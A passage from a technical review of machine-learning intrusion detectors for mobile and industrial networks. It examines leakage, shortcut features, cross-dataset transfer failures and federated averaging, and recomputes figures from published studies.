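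The rows use different models, scores and corrected versions, so results can be compared only within a row. The average also hides large changes for individual attacks. In the tests by Engelen and colleagues, F1 on botnet traffic rose from 0.60 to 0.99. On the original data, the forest had learned to identify botnets by the packets that reject a connection, so it was detecting failed connections. It also classified the leftover records by details such as header length, which depend on the attack tool and are unrelated to the harm it does.

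### A second network and an unlikely success

Campos also trained models on the 2017 dataset and tested them on the 2018 one, then did the reverse. The networks in the two datasets have different layouts, but the attacks mostly use the same tools.

| Binary F1 | 2017 to 2018 | 2018 to 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest | 0.776 | 0.459 |
| AdaBoost, another tree ensemble | 0.517 | 0.430 |
| XGBoost | 0.381 | 0.274 |

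Campos concludes that the models transfer poorly, which is true if their scores are compared with 0.997. The random forest lost much less when compared with its scores on held-out runs. It scored 0.776 on the 2018 data, about the same as the 0.767 it reached when trained on other runs from 2018. In the other direction it scored 0.459, compared with 0.519 on held-out runs. Much of the apparent loss from moving to a new network had therefore already appeared within a single network, once near-copies were kept out of the training set. XGBoost did lose a great deal more when the network changed. Both datasets were the uncorrected versions, so record errors also affect these figures.

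In one of Campos's results, a classifier detected a relatively high share of the cross-site scripting attacks in CSE-CIC-IDS2018. This is suspicious because the text sent to the web page identifies such an attack, and flow records contain no text. Campos suspects that the model used side effects of the script that generated the attacks, such as its timing or the number of bytes sent. The class has only 230 flows, from two runs. If both runs used the same script, holding out one of them would remove the near-copies from the training data but not the script's side effects.

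The same limitation may explain the 99.3 per cent on UNSW-NB15. Flood found that the protocol and time-to-live values alone separated that dataset's attacks from its harmless traffic with 98 per cent accuracy. The time-to-live values seem to reveal which operating system a machine runs, and the attacked machines had a different mix of operating systems from the others. This shortcut is present in every run, so testing on held-out runs cannot expose it.

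### The destination port and other shortcuts

Engelen and colleagues recommend removing addresses, source ports and times from a detector's input, but call the use of the destination port "up for debate". The destination port is a number that identifies which service on the receiving machine a packet is for. FTP file transfers, for example, normally use port 21.

There is a reasonable argument for keeping the destination port as a model input, since an attacker who wants to guess FTP passwords has to contact the FTP server, and the same packet sizes can be normal for one service and strange for another. But a test network may have very little harmless traffic on the attacked port. Suppose 7,800 of the 8,000 flows to port 21 are password guesses. A rule that flags everything on port 21 would catch every guess with a precision of 97.5 per cent. In an office that transfers files by FTP all day,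 the same rule would flag every transfer.

An evaluator can check for this by retraining the model without the port, or by adding plenty of harmless traffic to the attacked services. LUCID's designers and the Oulu team both left ports out.

Flood's thesis describes six recurring faults in seven popular datasets: repetitive attacks, features that reveal the label for irrelevant reasons, unclear definitions of what counts as an attack, attacks that failed, variety caused only by network glitches, and wrong labels. Flood also trained random forests on one feature at a time, and many separated an attack from harmless traffic almost perfectly. In the 2018 data, a forest trained on the initial window size, which is the amount of data a sender will accept at the start of a connection, identified Hulk with near-perfect F1. In the 2017 data, a forest trained on the same feature detected no Hulk flows.

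These faults also weaken the case for LUCID's neural network. Flood repeated part of LUCID's test on CIC-IDS2017 and compared LUCID with a random forest that received only the duration and two measures of total size for each flow. Both had an F1 of 0.997. LUCID might still do better on more varied traffic, but this dataset cannot show whether it does.

Timing can be an even stronger shortcut. CADE, a method by Yang and colleagues for spotting attacks unlike those in its training data, had received the time of each flow as an input. On the original 2018 data, removing the time cut its F1 on infiltration from 0.9999 to 0.05, so some of its success had come from the shortcut. On corrected data without the time, CADE still scored above 0.99 on infiltration and Hulk and failed completely only on password guessing, so the faulty records had caused some of its failures.

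Flood's review of 38 papers that used these datasets, most of them published at leading conferences, suggests that few researchers look for such problems. Almost all the papers used mislabelled or unclear data, and only a handful showed signs that anyone had examined the packets.

The problem extends beyond network traffic. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 machine-learning papers from leading security conferences, four of them on network intrusion, and found at least three of ten common mistakes in every one. Data snooping, their term for training with information that would not be available in practice, was at least partly present in 73 per cent of the papers. It includes choosing features with the help of the test set, ignoring the order of events, and cleaning the data with knowledge of the results. Arp and colleagues also surveyed the researchers who wrote the papers, and all 49 who replied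 agreed that their own paper might contain at least one of the mistakes.

### Leakage-aware tests on 5G data

Some recent studies of 5G traffic set out to prevent leakage. In *An empirical assessment of ML models for 5G network intrusion detection*, Bouke and Abdullah (2024) compared 13 models on 5G-NIDD, the dataset from the Oulu test network, and described their data preparation as leakage-free. Nearest neighbours had the highest accuracy. This method gives each flow the label of the most similar training flows, so it benefits more directly than any other from near-copies in the training set. Its accuracy may partly reflect such copies, and a test with held-out runs would be needed to rule this out.

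*Supervised Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection for 5G Networks* (2026) reports a similar pattern. The nearest-neighbours method reached 99.79 per cent accuracy, while two other standard methods reached 79 and 81 per cent. The paper attributes the high score partly to the uniformity of the attack traffic. It calls its data 5G-NIDD, but describes 24,932 records from a simulated radio network, including attacks inside the 5G core. The Oulu dataset known as 5G-NIDD has 1.2 million flows from real base stations and no 5G core, so the scores are not comparable.

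Al-Ali and Malekzadeh (2026), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence for detection of denial-of-service attacks in 5G network environments*, give the most detailed account of their precautions. They split traffic from two virtual 5G slices before doing anything else, then used only the training part to choose features, scale the numbers and create synthetic attack samples. A convolutional network had the best F1, 0.983, followed by a recurrent network and a third deep network at 0.980. A random forest reached 0.968.

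These steps stop test data from leaking into the preparation. Ilias and colleagues, for example, filled in missing values in 5G-NIDD with class averages, which such rules should prevent. But Al-Ali and Malekzadeh split the flows at random, so near-identical flows from one attack could still end up in both the training and test sets. They acknowledge that a split by time would be stricter. They also kept both the source and destination ports among their nine features.

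Some of their numbers also need checking. For all 12 models, the share of attacks correctly flagged equals the share of harmless flows correctly ignored, to within about a tenth of a percentage point. Both rates are 99.3 per cent for the convolutional network and 80.1 per cent for the weakest model. The two rates are rarely this close for any classifier, and it is very unlikely that they would be for all 12.

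Scores on 5G data therefore stay high under these precautions, but the precautions do not remove the largest known source of leakage. For a stricter test on 5G-NIDD, researchers could train on one base station and test on the other, although the attacks on the two stations used the same tools only minutes apart. They could also hold out one of the two slow-rate tools or a whole family of attacks. In each case, they would first have to remove the record numbers and start times, which may reveal the attack timetable.

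### The case for benchmarks

Public datasets became popular for good reasons. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)* says that researchers had no reliable data for testing anomaly detectors, and that most of the 11 earlier datasets it examined were out of date. Sharing a dataset lets two teams compare models without sharing a network. It also provides a quick first test, since a detector that cannot recognise a simple flooding attack in laboratory data is not worth installing at a base station.

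The audits were possible because the New Brunswick team had published its packets, attack times and software. This let Engelen and colleagues find the mistakes and fix most of them. Nobody outside a telecoms company can audit its private data in this way.

But a shared benchmark is useful only if it separates good detectors from bad ones. When a random forest given only three numbers matches a neural network at 0.997, further gains on the same test mean very little. Scores on the original CIC-IDS2017 are also not comparable with scores on its several repaired versions. Publishing more datasets does not solve these problems by itself. Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025), in *Network Intrusion Datasets*, point out that many recent datasets remain largely unknown and unanalysed, so researchers cannot tell which suit a given purpose.

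Flood proposes deciding in advance what kind of change a detector should handle, then generating traffic to test it. To demonstrate this, Flood generated denial-of-service attacks with 60 combinations of web-page size and attacker bandwidth, whereas CIC-IDS2017 had only one combination for Hulk. When the training and test attacks came from separate runs of this process, they overlapped much less than in an ordinary split of the original data. The traffic is still artificial, but a detector that passes the test at least does not depend on one page of 11,595 bytes.

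## Experiments that train on one network and test on another

A held-out attack run still comes from the same network and recording software as the training data. An operator who installs a detector trained elsewhere also needs to know whether it will work with different equipment and users. To measure this, researchers run cross-dataset tests, in which they train a detector on traffic from one network and test it on traffic from another without retraining. Scores nearly always fall, and many are no better than those of a program that raises an alarm on everything.

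None of these tests uses 6G traffic. Most use the public datasets described earlier, and only a few use 5G test networks.

### Four small detectors on three industrial networks

In *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, published in July 2026, Hakim, Uddin and Anich used Edge-IIoTset to train four detectors small enough for cheap edge hardware, then tested them on two other datasets. Gotham 2025 contains packets from 104 connected devices. WUSTL-IIoT-2021 contains flow records from a test version of an industrial control system. Argus, the program also used for 5G-NIDD, produced those records.

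The three datasets record different things, so the models could use only what all three have in common. This came to 16 yes-or-no inputs:

- Four inputs show which TCP flags are set.
- Eight inputs give the category of the source and destination ports: none, well-known (below 1024), registered (1024 to 49151) or dynamic (49152 and above).
- Four inputs give the protocol: TCP, UDP, ICMP or other.

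Hakim and colleagues grouped the ports to stop the models from memorising exact port numbers. WUSTL-IIoT-2021 has no TCP flags, so they set the four flag inputs to zero.

The models were a decision tree, a feed-forward network with 426 parameters, a small convolutional network and a small LSTM. The table gives their F1 scores, using the natural share of attacks in the two new datasets. The last column gives the F1 score from flagging every record, which is 2π/(1 + π) for an attack share of π.

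| Test data | Attack share | Decision tree | Feed-forward | Convolutional | LSTM | Flag everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edge-IIoTset | 50% | 0.972 | 0.972 | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.667 |
| Gotham | 10.6% | 0.180 | 0.253 | 0.192 | 0.275 | 0.192 |
| WUSTL-IIoT-2021 | 7.3% | 0.134 | 0.104 | 0.102 | 0.093 | 0.136 |

On WUSTL-IIoT-2021, all four models did worse than a program that flags everything. On Gotham, only the feed-forward network and the LSTM did better.

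This was a severe test because four binary flags, two ports with four categories each, and four protocols allow only 2⁴ × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 different inputs. Without the flags, WUSTL-IIoT-2021 allows only 64. Each model therefore works like a lookup table with at most 1,024 entries, which helps explain why the decision tree and the feed-forward network disagreed on only 5 of 59,893 test records from Edge-IIoTset. These scores do not show how well a detector would transfer if it also received packet sizes and timing, which would give it much more information.

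The ranking of the models is also uncertain. The convolutional network scored 0.194 on the other Gotham sample, which the team calls balanced. When the team repeated the training five times, the network averaged 0.277 on that sample, the highest of the four models, with a standard deviation of 0.106. Hakim and colleagues advise against using this network under any condition they tested, but its poor score in the main results may partly reflect an unlucky training run.

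### False alarms and a doubtful reversal

The scores that Hakim and colleagues report for the decision tree on WUSTL-IIoT-2021 imply a false-positive rate of about 99 per cent. Among 1,000 records with the dataset's natural share of attacks, 73 would be attacks and 927 would be harmless. With a recall of 97.6 per cent, the tree would catch about 71 of the attacks. With an accuracy of 7.8 per cent, it would classify only 78 records correctly, including about 7 harmless ones. The other 920 harmless records would be false alarms.

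The same calculation gives the false-positive rates of the other models. The last two columns show the F1 each model would have if half the records were attacks.

| Model | Gotham: recall | Gotham: false-positive rate | WUSTL: recall | WUSTL: false-positive rate | Gotham: F1 at half attacks | WUSTL: F1 at half attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 57% | 56% | 98% | 99% | 0.53 | 0.66 |
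| Feed-forward | 58% | 36% | 74% | 99% | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Convolutional | 46% | 39% | 73% | 98% | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| LSTM | 61% | 34% | 67% | 99% | 0.63 | 0.50 |

On Gotham, the decision tree flagged attacks and harmless records at almost the same rate, so its alarms were almost useless for telling them apart. On WUSTL-IIoT-2021, every model was more likely to flag a harmless record than an attack. The LSTM classified only about 32 of every 1,000 records as harmless, and roughly three quarters of those were attacks. Reversing its classifications would have made it a better detector, but an operator would need labelled traffic from the new network to discover this.

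Hakim and colleagues also ran a second test on each dataset, using samples they call balanced. In that test, every model scored higher on WUSTL-IIoT-2021 than on Gotham, but with the natural share of attacks, every model scored lower on WUSTL-IIoT-2021. They conclude that the choice of test can reverse which network appears harder.

The published figures show that the samples were not balanced. A detector's errors consist of missed attacks and false alarms. With attack share π, recall r and precision p, the missed attacks make up π(1 − r) of all records and the false alarms make up πr(1/p − 1). Adding these and solving for π gives

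π = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − 2r + r/p)

For the decision tree on the supposedly balanced WUSTL sample, accuracy was 0.363, precision 0.363 and recall 0.976, so π = 0.637/1.737, or 37 per cent. On Gotham, accuracy was 0.441, precision 0.101 and recall 0.563, so π = 0.559/5.448, or 10 per cent. The other three models' results give the same shares for both datasets. For Edge-IIoTset, the formula gives the expected 50 per cent.

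The supposedly balanced test therefore compared a sample with 37 per cent attacks to one with 10 per cent. Flagging everything would score 0.54 on the first and 0.19 on the second, so the difference in attack share is enough to explain the higher scores on WUSTL-IIoT-2021. The last two columns of the table show that if both samples had been half attacks, two models would have scored higher on one dataset and two on the other. This contradicts the claim that the order reverses for every model.

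The difference between recall and the false-positive rate does not depend on the share of attacks in the data. By that measure, WUSTL-IIoT-2021 was harder for all four models, though only slightly for the decision tree. Hakim and colleagues are right that changing the attack share can greatly change F1 even when the detector stays the same. Even the natural attack shares in their data, 7 and 11 per cent, are far above the one in 10,000 used in the base-rate examples earlier.

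### The missing port

To find out why the models failed, Hakim and colleagues measured how much each input contributed to the predictions of the decision tree and the feed-forward network. The five most influential inputs, all port categories, accounted for 83 per cent of the total influence in the tree and 73 per cent in the feed-forward network.

The decision tree relied most on whether a record had a destination port. In Edge-IIoTset, 40.5 per cent of attack records had none, compared with only 0.42 per cent in Gotham and 0.09 per cent in WUSTL-IIoT-2021. Replacing exact port numbers with categories had therefore left the models with a similar but cruder shortcut.

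The missing ports may not be a property of the attacks. ICMP messages have no ports, but they made up only 11.5 per cent of the training traffic. If half of all the training traffic was malicious, ICMP can account for at most 23 per cent of the attack records. Almost all the rest of the traffic was TCP, and every TCP packet has a destination port. At least 17 per cent of the attack records therefore seem to lack a port that the original packet must have had, probably because exporting or processing the data removed it.

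This shortcut cannot fully explain the results. A model that recognises attacks by a missing port should miss attacks on WUSTL-IIoT-2021, where the port is nearly always present, but the decision tree flagged almost everything. Other port categories may be responsible, or the zeros in place of the TCP flags may be, since real TCP packets normally have at least one flag set. Hakim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the effect of the zeros. Removing the flags from all three datasets and retraining the models would test it.

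They also give no transfer scores for models that received exact port numbers, so it is unclear whether the categories helped. Leaving ports out does not fully solve the problem either. Hakim and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Muhammad Ahmad Bilal and colleagues that excluded both ports and addresses, yet its models still lost up to 30 percentage points of F1, averaged over the classes, when trained on one industrial dataset and tested on another.

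The team also ran a small evasion test with HopSkipJump, an algorithm that queries a detector repeatedly to search for a small change to the input that changes its classification. Accuracy fell from about 95 per cent to about 50 per cent for the decision tree and the convolutional network, and to 6 per cent for the feed-forward network and the LSTM, the two models that had transferred best to Gotham. But the test used only 100 samples per model and one run, so the figures near 50 per cent have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The team also did not report whether the altered inputs still described possible traffic; no real packet could have a value of 0.4 for "uses TCP", for example.

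### Earlier tests, from 2022 to 2024

Researchers had found the same problem years earlier with richer inputs. In *Towards Model Generalization for Intrusion Detection* (2022), Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues studied four anomaly detectors: an autoencoder; principal component analysis, a simpler way to compress and rebuild the input; an isolation forest, which measures how easily random splits separate a record from the rest; and a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal traffic. They trained each detector on 50,000 harmless flows from CIC-IDS2017 or CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and tested it on both datasets.

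Accuracy fell by an average of 25.63 per cent in relative terms, from about 90 per cent to 67 per cent, when the detectors were tested on the other dataset. Attacks made up about 73 per cent of each test set, so flagging everything as an attack would have given an accuracy of about 73 per cent. Only three of the eight transfers exceeded that accuracy, one of them by less than 0.1 percentage points.

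That narrow winner was the one-class support vector machine trained on the 2018 data. Its recall and precision on the 2017 data imply a false-positive rate above 99 per cent, but its anomaly scores were still useful. Verkerken and colleagues measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random attack receives a higher anomaly score than a random harmless flow. Guessing gives 0.5, and this detector reached 0.77, the best result of any transfer. Much of its failure therefore came from a threshold that was wrong for the new network. The autoencoder's AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.64 in one direction and from 0.92 to 0.58 in the other, so no threshold would have made it a good detector.

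Layeghy and Portmann (2022), in *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, compared seven models on four datasets: UNSW-NB15, Bot-IoT, TON_IoT and CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They used versions that other researchers had converted to the same 43 features. Four models learned from labelled attacks and three only from harmless traffic. No model worked well on all the datasets. The average F1 fell by 56 percentage points for the models trained on labelled attacks and by 28 for the others.

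They also found that a model could score high in one direction of transfer and low in the other. Extra Trees, an ensemble of decision trees, had an F1 of 94.8 per cent when trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on Bot-IoT, but 4.9 per cent in the opposite direction. Much of this difference comes from the share of attacks in the test data, which is 99.6 per cent in Bot-IoT and 4 per cent in UNSW-NB15. Flagging every record as an attack would give an F1 of 99.8 per cent on Bot-IoT and 7.7 per cent on UNSW-NB15, both higher than the Extra Trees scores.

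The models trained on Bot-IoT saw very little harmless traffic, only about 3,600 records in a sample of a million. Three of them, including a neural network, had identical F1 scores on each of the other datasets: 22.32, 85.50 and 4.90 per cent. They had probably all learned the same simple rule. Layeghy and Portmann traced the classifications made by Extra Trees to a single feature, the highest time-to-live value in the flow. Flood found that this value was one of those that could separate attacks from harmless traffic in UNSW-NB15. The same research group produced UNSW-NB15, Bot-IoT and TON_IoT, so a detector might transfer between them by using a shortcut they share.

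The experiment by Layeghy and Portmann gives little reason to expect a neural network to transfer better than a well-chosen tree ensemble. The average F1 over all 12 transfers was 37 per cent for the feed-forward network, 36 for both the LSTM and Extra Trees, and 19 for the random forest. They conclude that deep networks transfer better on average than the tree ensembles, but they measured the fall in F1, which favours a model with a low score to begin with. Their feed-forward network had an F1 of only 46 per cent on its own CSE-CIC-IDS2018 data, so its score had little room to fall.

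In *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti (2022) used a framework they call XeNIDS to ask whether a company with plenty of harmless traffic from its own network but few labelled attacks could train or test its detector on attacks recorded elsewhere. They argue that this can work because an attack behaves in much the same way on any network. For example, a flood always involves a great deal of traffic in a short time, and a hijacked machine has to contact its controller wherever it is.

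One experiment used six datasets to test detectors on attacks from networks other than the one they were trained on. The detectors did much worse on these attacks than on those from their own network, but improved greatly once the training data included such attacks. The harmless traffic always came from the detector's own network, so the experiment did not measure how many false alarms a detector would raise on a new network.

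*On the Cross-Dataset Generalization of Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (Cantone, Marrocco and Bria, 2024) reports 1,728 experiments with four kinds of classifier. Scores were nearly perfect when a classifier was trained and tested on the same dataset, but mostly about as good as chance when it was tested on a different one, except for a few combinations of attack and dataset. The evidence is narrower than the number of experiments suggests, because all the traffic comes from two recordings made with much the same tools. The four datasets are the original and corrected versions of CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018.

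### Newer studies and the score to beat

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 repeated the test on the same two New Brunswick recordings that Campos used. Berjawi, Khatoun and Fenza (2025) found in *Evaluating the Generalization of Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models* that performance declined significantly for every type of model, though a feed-forward network transferred better than the traditional methods.

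In *SHAP-Guided Feature Selection for Cross-Dataset Generalization in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Kılıç and Şengül (2026) trained tree ensembles to distinguish eight classes of traffic. Their average F1 across the classes fell from about 0.90 on the 2017 data to 0.127 for a random forest and 0.119 for XGBoost on the 2018 data, although overall accuracy stayed high. If about 83 per cent of the 2018 flows are harmless, a program that labelled every flow harmless would score 0.91 on the harmless class and zero on the other seven, for an average of 0.11, only slightly below both models.

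*Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses features that summarise how evenly packet sizes and times are spread within a flow. It reports that a tree ensemble using 12 of these features fell from an F1 of 0.965 on the 2017 data to 0.606 on the 2018 data, where it detected only 6.4 per cent of the attacks. With that recall, F1 for the attack class could not exceed 0.12, so the reported 0.606 must be an average that includes harmless traffic. The AUC on the 2018 data was 0.53, close to guessing.

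Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, tested three simple models on UNSW-NB15 and TON_IoT, using seven features that the datasets share. A random forest was at least 95 per cent accurate when trained and tested on the same dataset, but under 40 per cent accurate when trained on either one and tested on the other. Logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the features, had an F1 of 0.875 when trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on TON_IoT, but it flagged practically everything as an attack. The formula used above gives an attack share of 78 per cent for this test set, and the false-positive rate works out at almost exactly 100 per cent.

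The table puts some of these results beside the score of a program that gives every record the same verdict.

| Study and model | Trained on | Tested on | Score after the move | Same verdict for everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verkerken and colleagues, one-class support vector machine | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | CIC-IDS2017 | Accuracy 0.736 | 0.736 |
| Layeghy and Portmann, Extra Trees | UNSW-NB15 | Bot-IoT | F1 0.948 | 0.998 |
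| Layeghy and Portmann, Extra Trees | Bot-IoT | UNSW-NB15 | F1 0.049 | 0.077 |
| Kılıç and Şengül, random forest | CIC-IDS2017 | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Average F1 0.127 | About 0.11 |
| Hossain and colleagues, logistic regression | UNSW-NB15 | TON_IoT | F1 0.875 | 0.876 |

Different ways of averaging F1 may also explain why studies disagree about the same pair of datasets. Cantone and colleagues cite an experiment by Popoola and colleagues in which a model trained on TON_IoT had an F1 of 79 per cent on UNSW-NB15. Layeghy and Portmann used the same converted datasets, but none of their four models trained on labelled attacks exceeded 0.4 per cent on the same test. The two results could be compatible if the 79 per cent is an average weighted by class size, because on data with 4 per cent attacks, a detector that never raised an alarm would score about 94 per cent on such an average.

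*Semantic Multi-Agent Intrusion Detection for IoT* (2026) seems to contradict the other results, but its F1 scores are not enough to show that its system transfers. The system was trained on CICIoT2023 and kept an F1 above 0.88 on IoT-23, Bot-IoT and TON_IoT. On the versions of Bot-IoT and TON_IoT discussed above, flagging all traffic as attacks would give an F1 of 0.998 and 0.876 respectively. The paper plausibly attributes its particularly good result on Bot-IoT to floods and scans that resemble those in the training data. The false-positive rate on each new dataset would settle whether the system transfers.

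Some papers also use the term "cross-dataset generalization" for a much easier test. *A Hybrid CNN-LSTM Intrusion Detection Framework for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports 98.7 per cent accuracy on CICIDS2017 and 98.2 per cent on NSL-KDD, and treats the small gap as evidence that its network generalises. *From Detection to Response* (2026) does the same with 99.84 per cent on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and 95.30 per cent on UNSW-NB15, after adjusting the training to each dataset. Both seem to have trained a separate copy of the model on each dataset. Such results suggest that a design can learn from different kinds of data, but not that a trained detector can work on a new network.

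### Base stations and slices of one mobile network

A mobile operator might avoid the largest differences by moving a detector only between its own sites. The equipment and recording software would then be the same, and only the users, services and attacks would differ. There is very little evidence on how well this works.

Samarakoon and colleagues released separate 5G-NIDD files for the two base stations, so a detector could be trained on one station and tested on the other. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The stations were so alike that a good score would provide little evidence about performance at more varied sites. A poor score would be more informative, because it would show that a detector can fail after even a very small change.

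In the 2023 study *DTL-IDS*, Farzaneh, Shahriar and colleagues recorded about six million flows, including nine types of flood, on a 5G test network with two slices. They trained four kinds of neural network on this traffic, then adapted them to 5G-NIDD by keeping the early layers fixed and training new final layers on 5G-NIDD traffic. For comparison, they also trained the same kinds of network on 5G-NIDD from scratch.

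| Network | F1 on 5G-NIDD, from scratch | F1 on 5G-NIDD, adapted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM that reads in both directions | 85.60% | 90.85% |
| Convolutional | 86.96% | 88.86% |
| ResNet | 88.02% | 93.34% |
| Inception | 82.82% | 92.19% |

ResNet and Inception are larger convolutional designs from image recognition. All four networks improved, by between 2 and 9 percentage points. Farzaneh and colleagues combined the traffic of both slices for the first stage of training, so the study does not measure transfer between them. They also give no score for a network tested on 5G-NIDD without retraining.

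The size of the gain is uncertain. The adapted networks had two rounds of training, while the others had only one, with a very small step size. Longer training from scratch might have closed some of the gap. Farzaneh and colleagues also say they selected a million harmless flows from each dataset, but their table lists only 15,212 for 5G-NIDD. If they repeated flows to make up the difference before splitting the data, copies of the same flow could be in both the training and test sets.

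The Oulu team's small neural network had an accuracy of 99.85 per cent on 5G-NIDD, using features that included record numbers and time-to-live values. The networks trained from scratch in this study used eight ordinary features, such as duration and packet counts, and their accuracy was between 84 and 89 per cent. The two experiments also differ in their flow software, mix of traffic and training, so the gap does not show exactly how much the shortcuts raised accuracy, but it makes it more likely that they mattered.

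Ganiuly and Bolatbek (2025), in *Slice-Aware Spoofing Detection in 5G Networks Using Lightweight Machine Learning*, address slices more directly. They built a small 5G network from open-source software, with one slice for fast downloads, one for control messages that need short delays, and one for sensors that transmit occasionally. The attacker forged device identities or replayed recorded traffic. They trained logistic regression and a random forest on each slice's traffic separately and on the traffic of all three combined.

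The separate detectors had an F1 about 3 to 5 per cent higher than the combined one. Ganiuly and Bolatbek explain that download traffic dominated the combined data, so the combined detector learned less about the other two slices. This suggests that normal traffic differs enough between slices to affect a detector. But the combined detector was still trained on data from every slice. A detector trained on the download slice alone might do far worse on sensor traffic, and they do not report such a test.

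Detectors trained on two recording sessions kept more than 94 per cent of their F1 on a third, recorded under the same conditions. The whole dataset has only 13,896 flows from 20-minute sessions, so this test does not show whether the detectors would still work after a change of season, software or customers.

### Training on several networks

One remedy is to train on traffic from more than one network. Cantone and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarhan and colleagues in which models trained only on Bot-IoT had an average F1 of 9 per cent on UNSW-NB15, while models trained on both datasets averaged 96 per cent. The 96 per cent figure does not measure transfer, because those models had trained on both networks. A better test would be to train models on three networks and measure their performance on a fourth.

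Combining datasets can also create new shortcuts. Suppose an operator trains a detector on its own harmless traffic and on attacks recorded in another network, as in the XeNIDS experiments. If packets from the other network have higher time-to-live values, the detector can score perfectly by using those values to identify which network a flow came from. It would then miss attacks on the operator's own network. Apruzzese and colleagues warn that combining flow records from different sources can produce unreliable detectors. Adding harmless traffic from the other network to the training data would make this shortcut less useful.

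Removing suspicious features has helped only a little. When Kılıç and Şengül kept only the most influential features, the random forest's average F1 on the new network rose from 0.127 to 0.166, and removing the ports raised it to 0.207. XGBoost did not improve significantly. A feature may be influential on the old network because it is a shortcut, so selecting features by influence can keep the wrong ones.

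### Retraining on local traffic

An operator could also retrain an imported detector on a small amount of labelled local traffic. Hakim and colleagues tried this on Gotham. They set aside half of the supposedly balanced sample for testing and retrained the models on up to a quarter of the other half.

| Model | F1 before | Best F1 after | Local records needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 0.170 | 0.638 | 14,805 |
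| LSTM | Not stated | 0.585 | 2,961 |
| Feed-forward | 0.264 | 0.289 | 14,805 |
| Convolutional | Not stated | No improvement | None helped |

The LSTM's score fell again, to 0.429, when the data increased to 14,805 records. Hakim and colleagues suspect the drop came from how they adjusted the weights of attacks and harmless records for each sample, but they did not test this.

They conclude that the ability to recover depends on the model's design, but the training procedure could be just as important. They retrained the decision tree on all the original data plus the new records, but retrained the neural networks on only the new records, for five passes at a tenth of the original step size. If the networks still processed 256 records at a time, even the largest sample allowed only 290 small adjustments, compared with more than 12,000 larger ones in the original training. The feed-forward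 and convolutional networks might have recovered with longer retraining.

The local labels would also be hard to obtain. If 10 per cent of records are attacks, 2,961 records include about 300 attacks. A new edge site may not have 300 known attack records, and those it has may all come from one incident.

More local data does not guarantee a good result either. *Collaborative Zone-Adaptive Zero-Day Intrusion Detection for IoBT* (2026) adapted a detector developed on TON_IoT to UNSW-NB15, using about 111,000 labelled records from the new dataset. The detector's best accuracy was 71.64 per cent. This test was harder than the one on Gotham because the researchers withheld six attack types from the retraining to see whether the detector could recognise them.

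### Learning normal traffic on site

Layeghy and Portmann found that anomaly detectors, which need no labelled attacks for training, lost only half as much F1 as other models when tested on a different network, but the comparison is misleading. Their samples for the anomaly detectors contained equal numbers of attacks and harmless records, so flagging every record would give an F1 of 67 per cent on any of the datasets. The two versions of the one-class support vector machine averaged about 67 per cent on their own networks, so they had little detection ability to lose. The isolation forest averaged 76 per cent on its own networks and lost 50 points on others.

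The results of Verkerken and colleagues suggest that anomaly detectors work better when trained on the network they will protect. The autoencoder's AUC was 0.92 to 0.98 on the network it was trained on and 0.58 to 0.64 on the other. Training required only 50,000 harmless flows. The gateway discussed earlier, at 340 flows per second, would record that many in under three minutes, but an operator would need to sample over days or weeks to include the normal variation in traffic.

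This approach avoids most of the transfer problem, but somebody has to make sure that the training traffic contains no attacks. Verkerken and colleagues also used labelled attacks to choose the autoencoder's settings and threshold, which a new site could not do. An operator could instead set the threshold from local harmless traffic alone. That would limit false alarms at first, but the operator would not know how many attacks the detector misses.

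## Experiments with training shared across edge sites

A detector trained on several networks learns from more kinds of traffic, but operators and their customers are often unwilling to share their records, partly because labelled records show that an attack took place. Federated learning lets several sites train one detector by exchanging only model parameters, without sharing their traffic records.

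Hussain and colleagues propose a 6G design in which detectors on the edge servers train locally and a server in the operator's core network combines their updates. The experiments below only simulate this, usually by dividing a public dataset into "sites".

### Federated averaging

The standard method, federated averaging (FedAvg), repeats four steps:

1. A central server sends the current parameters, w, to every site.
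2. Each site k trains the model on its own traffic, usually for a few passes, and obtains new parameters w_k.
3. The site returns w_k to the server, along with its number of training samples, n_k.
4. The server averages the results, giving more weight to sites with more data:

w_new = Σ_k (n_k / n) w_k

Here n is the total number of samples across all sites. The four steps make up one round, and training usually takes dozens of rounds.

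Suppose a motorway site has 30,000 flows and a hospital site has 10,000, and one parameter starts at 0.50. Training raises it to 0.60 at the motorway and lowers it to 0.20 at the hospital. The new value is 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.50, so the two changes cancel out.

If each site took a single training step per round, averaging would give the same result as training on all the data in one place. Let F_k be the average loss at site k, and let η be the step size. Then

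Σ_k (n_k / n)(w − η∇F_k(w)) = w − η∇F(w)

where F is the average loss over everyone's data. But this would mean sending the parameters back and forth for every step, so in practice sites take many steps per round. Each site then moves towards the parameters that suit its own traffic, and the average may suit nobody.

For example, suppose two sites of equal size have losses 10w² and (w − 1)². The best shared value is w = 1/11, or about 0.09, because an error of the same size adds ten times as much loss at the first site as at the second. If both sites train to their own optimum, they return 0 and 1, and the server averages these to 0.5. The average loss there is about three times as high as at 0.09, and further rounds give 0.5 again.

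Several variants of FedAvg try to reduce this problem:

- **FedProx** adds a penalty, (μ/2)‖w_k − w‖², to each site's loss, which discourages it from moving far from the shared model.
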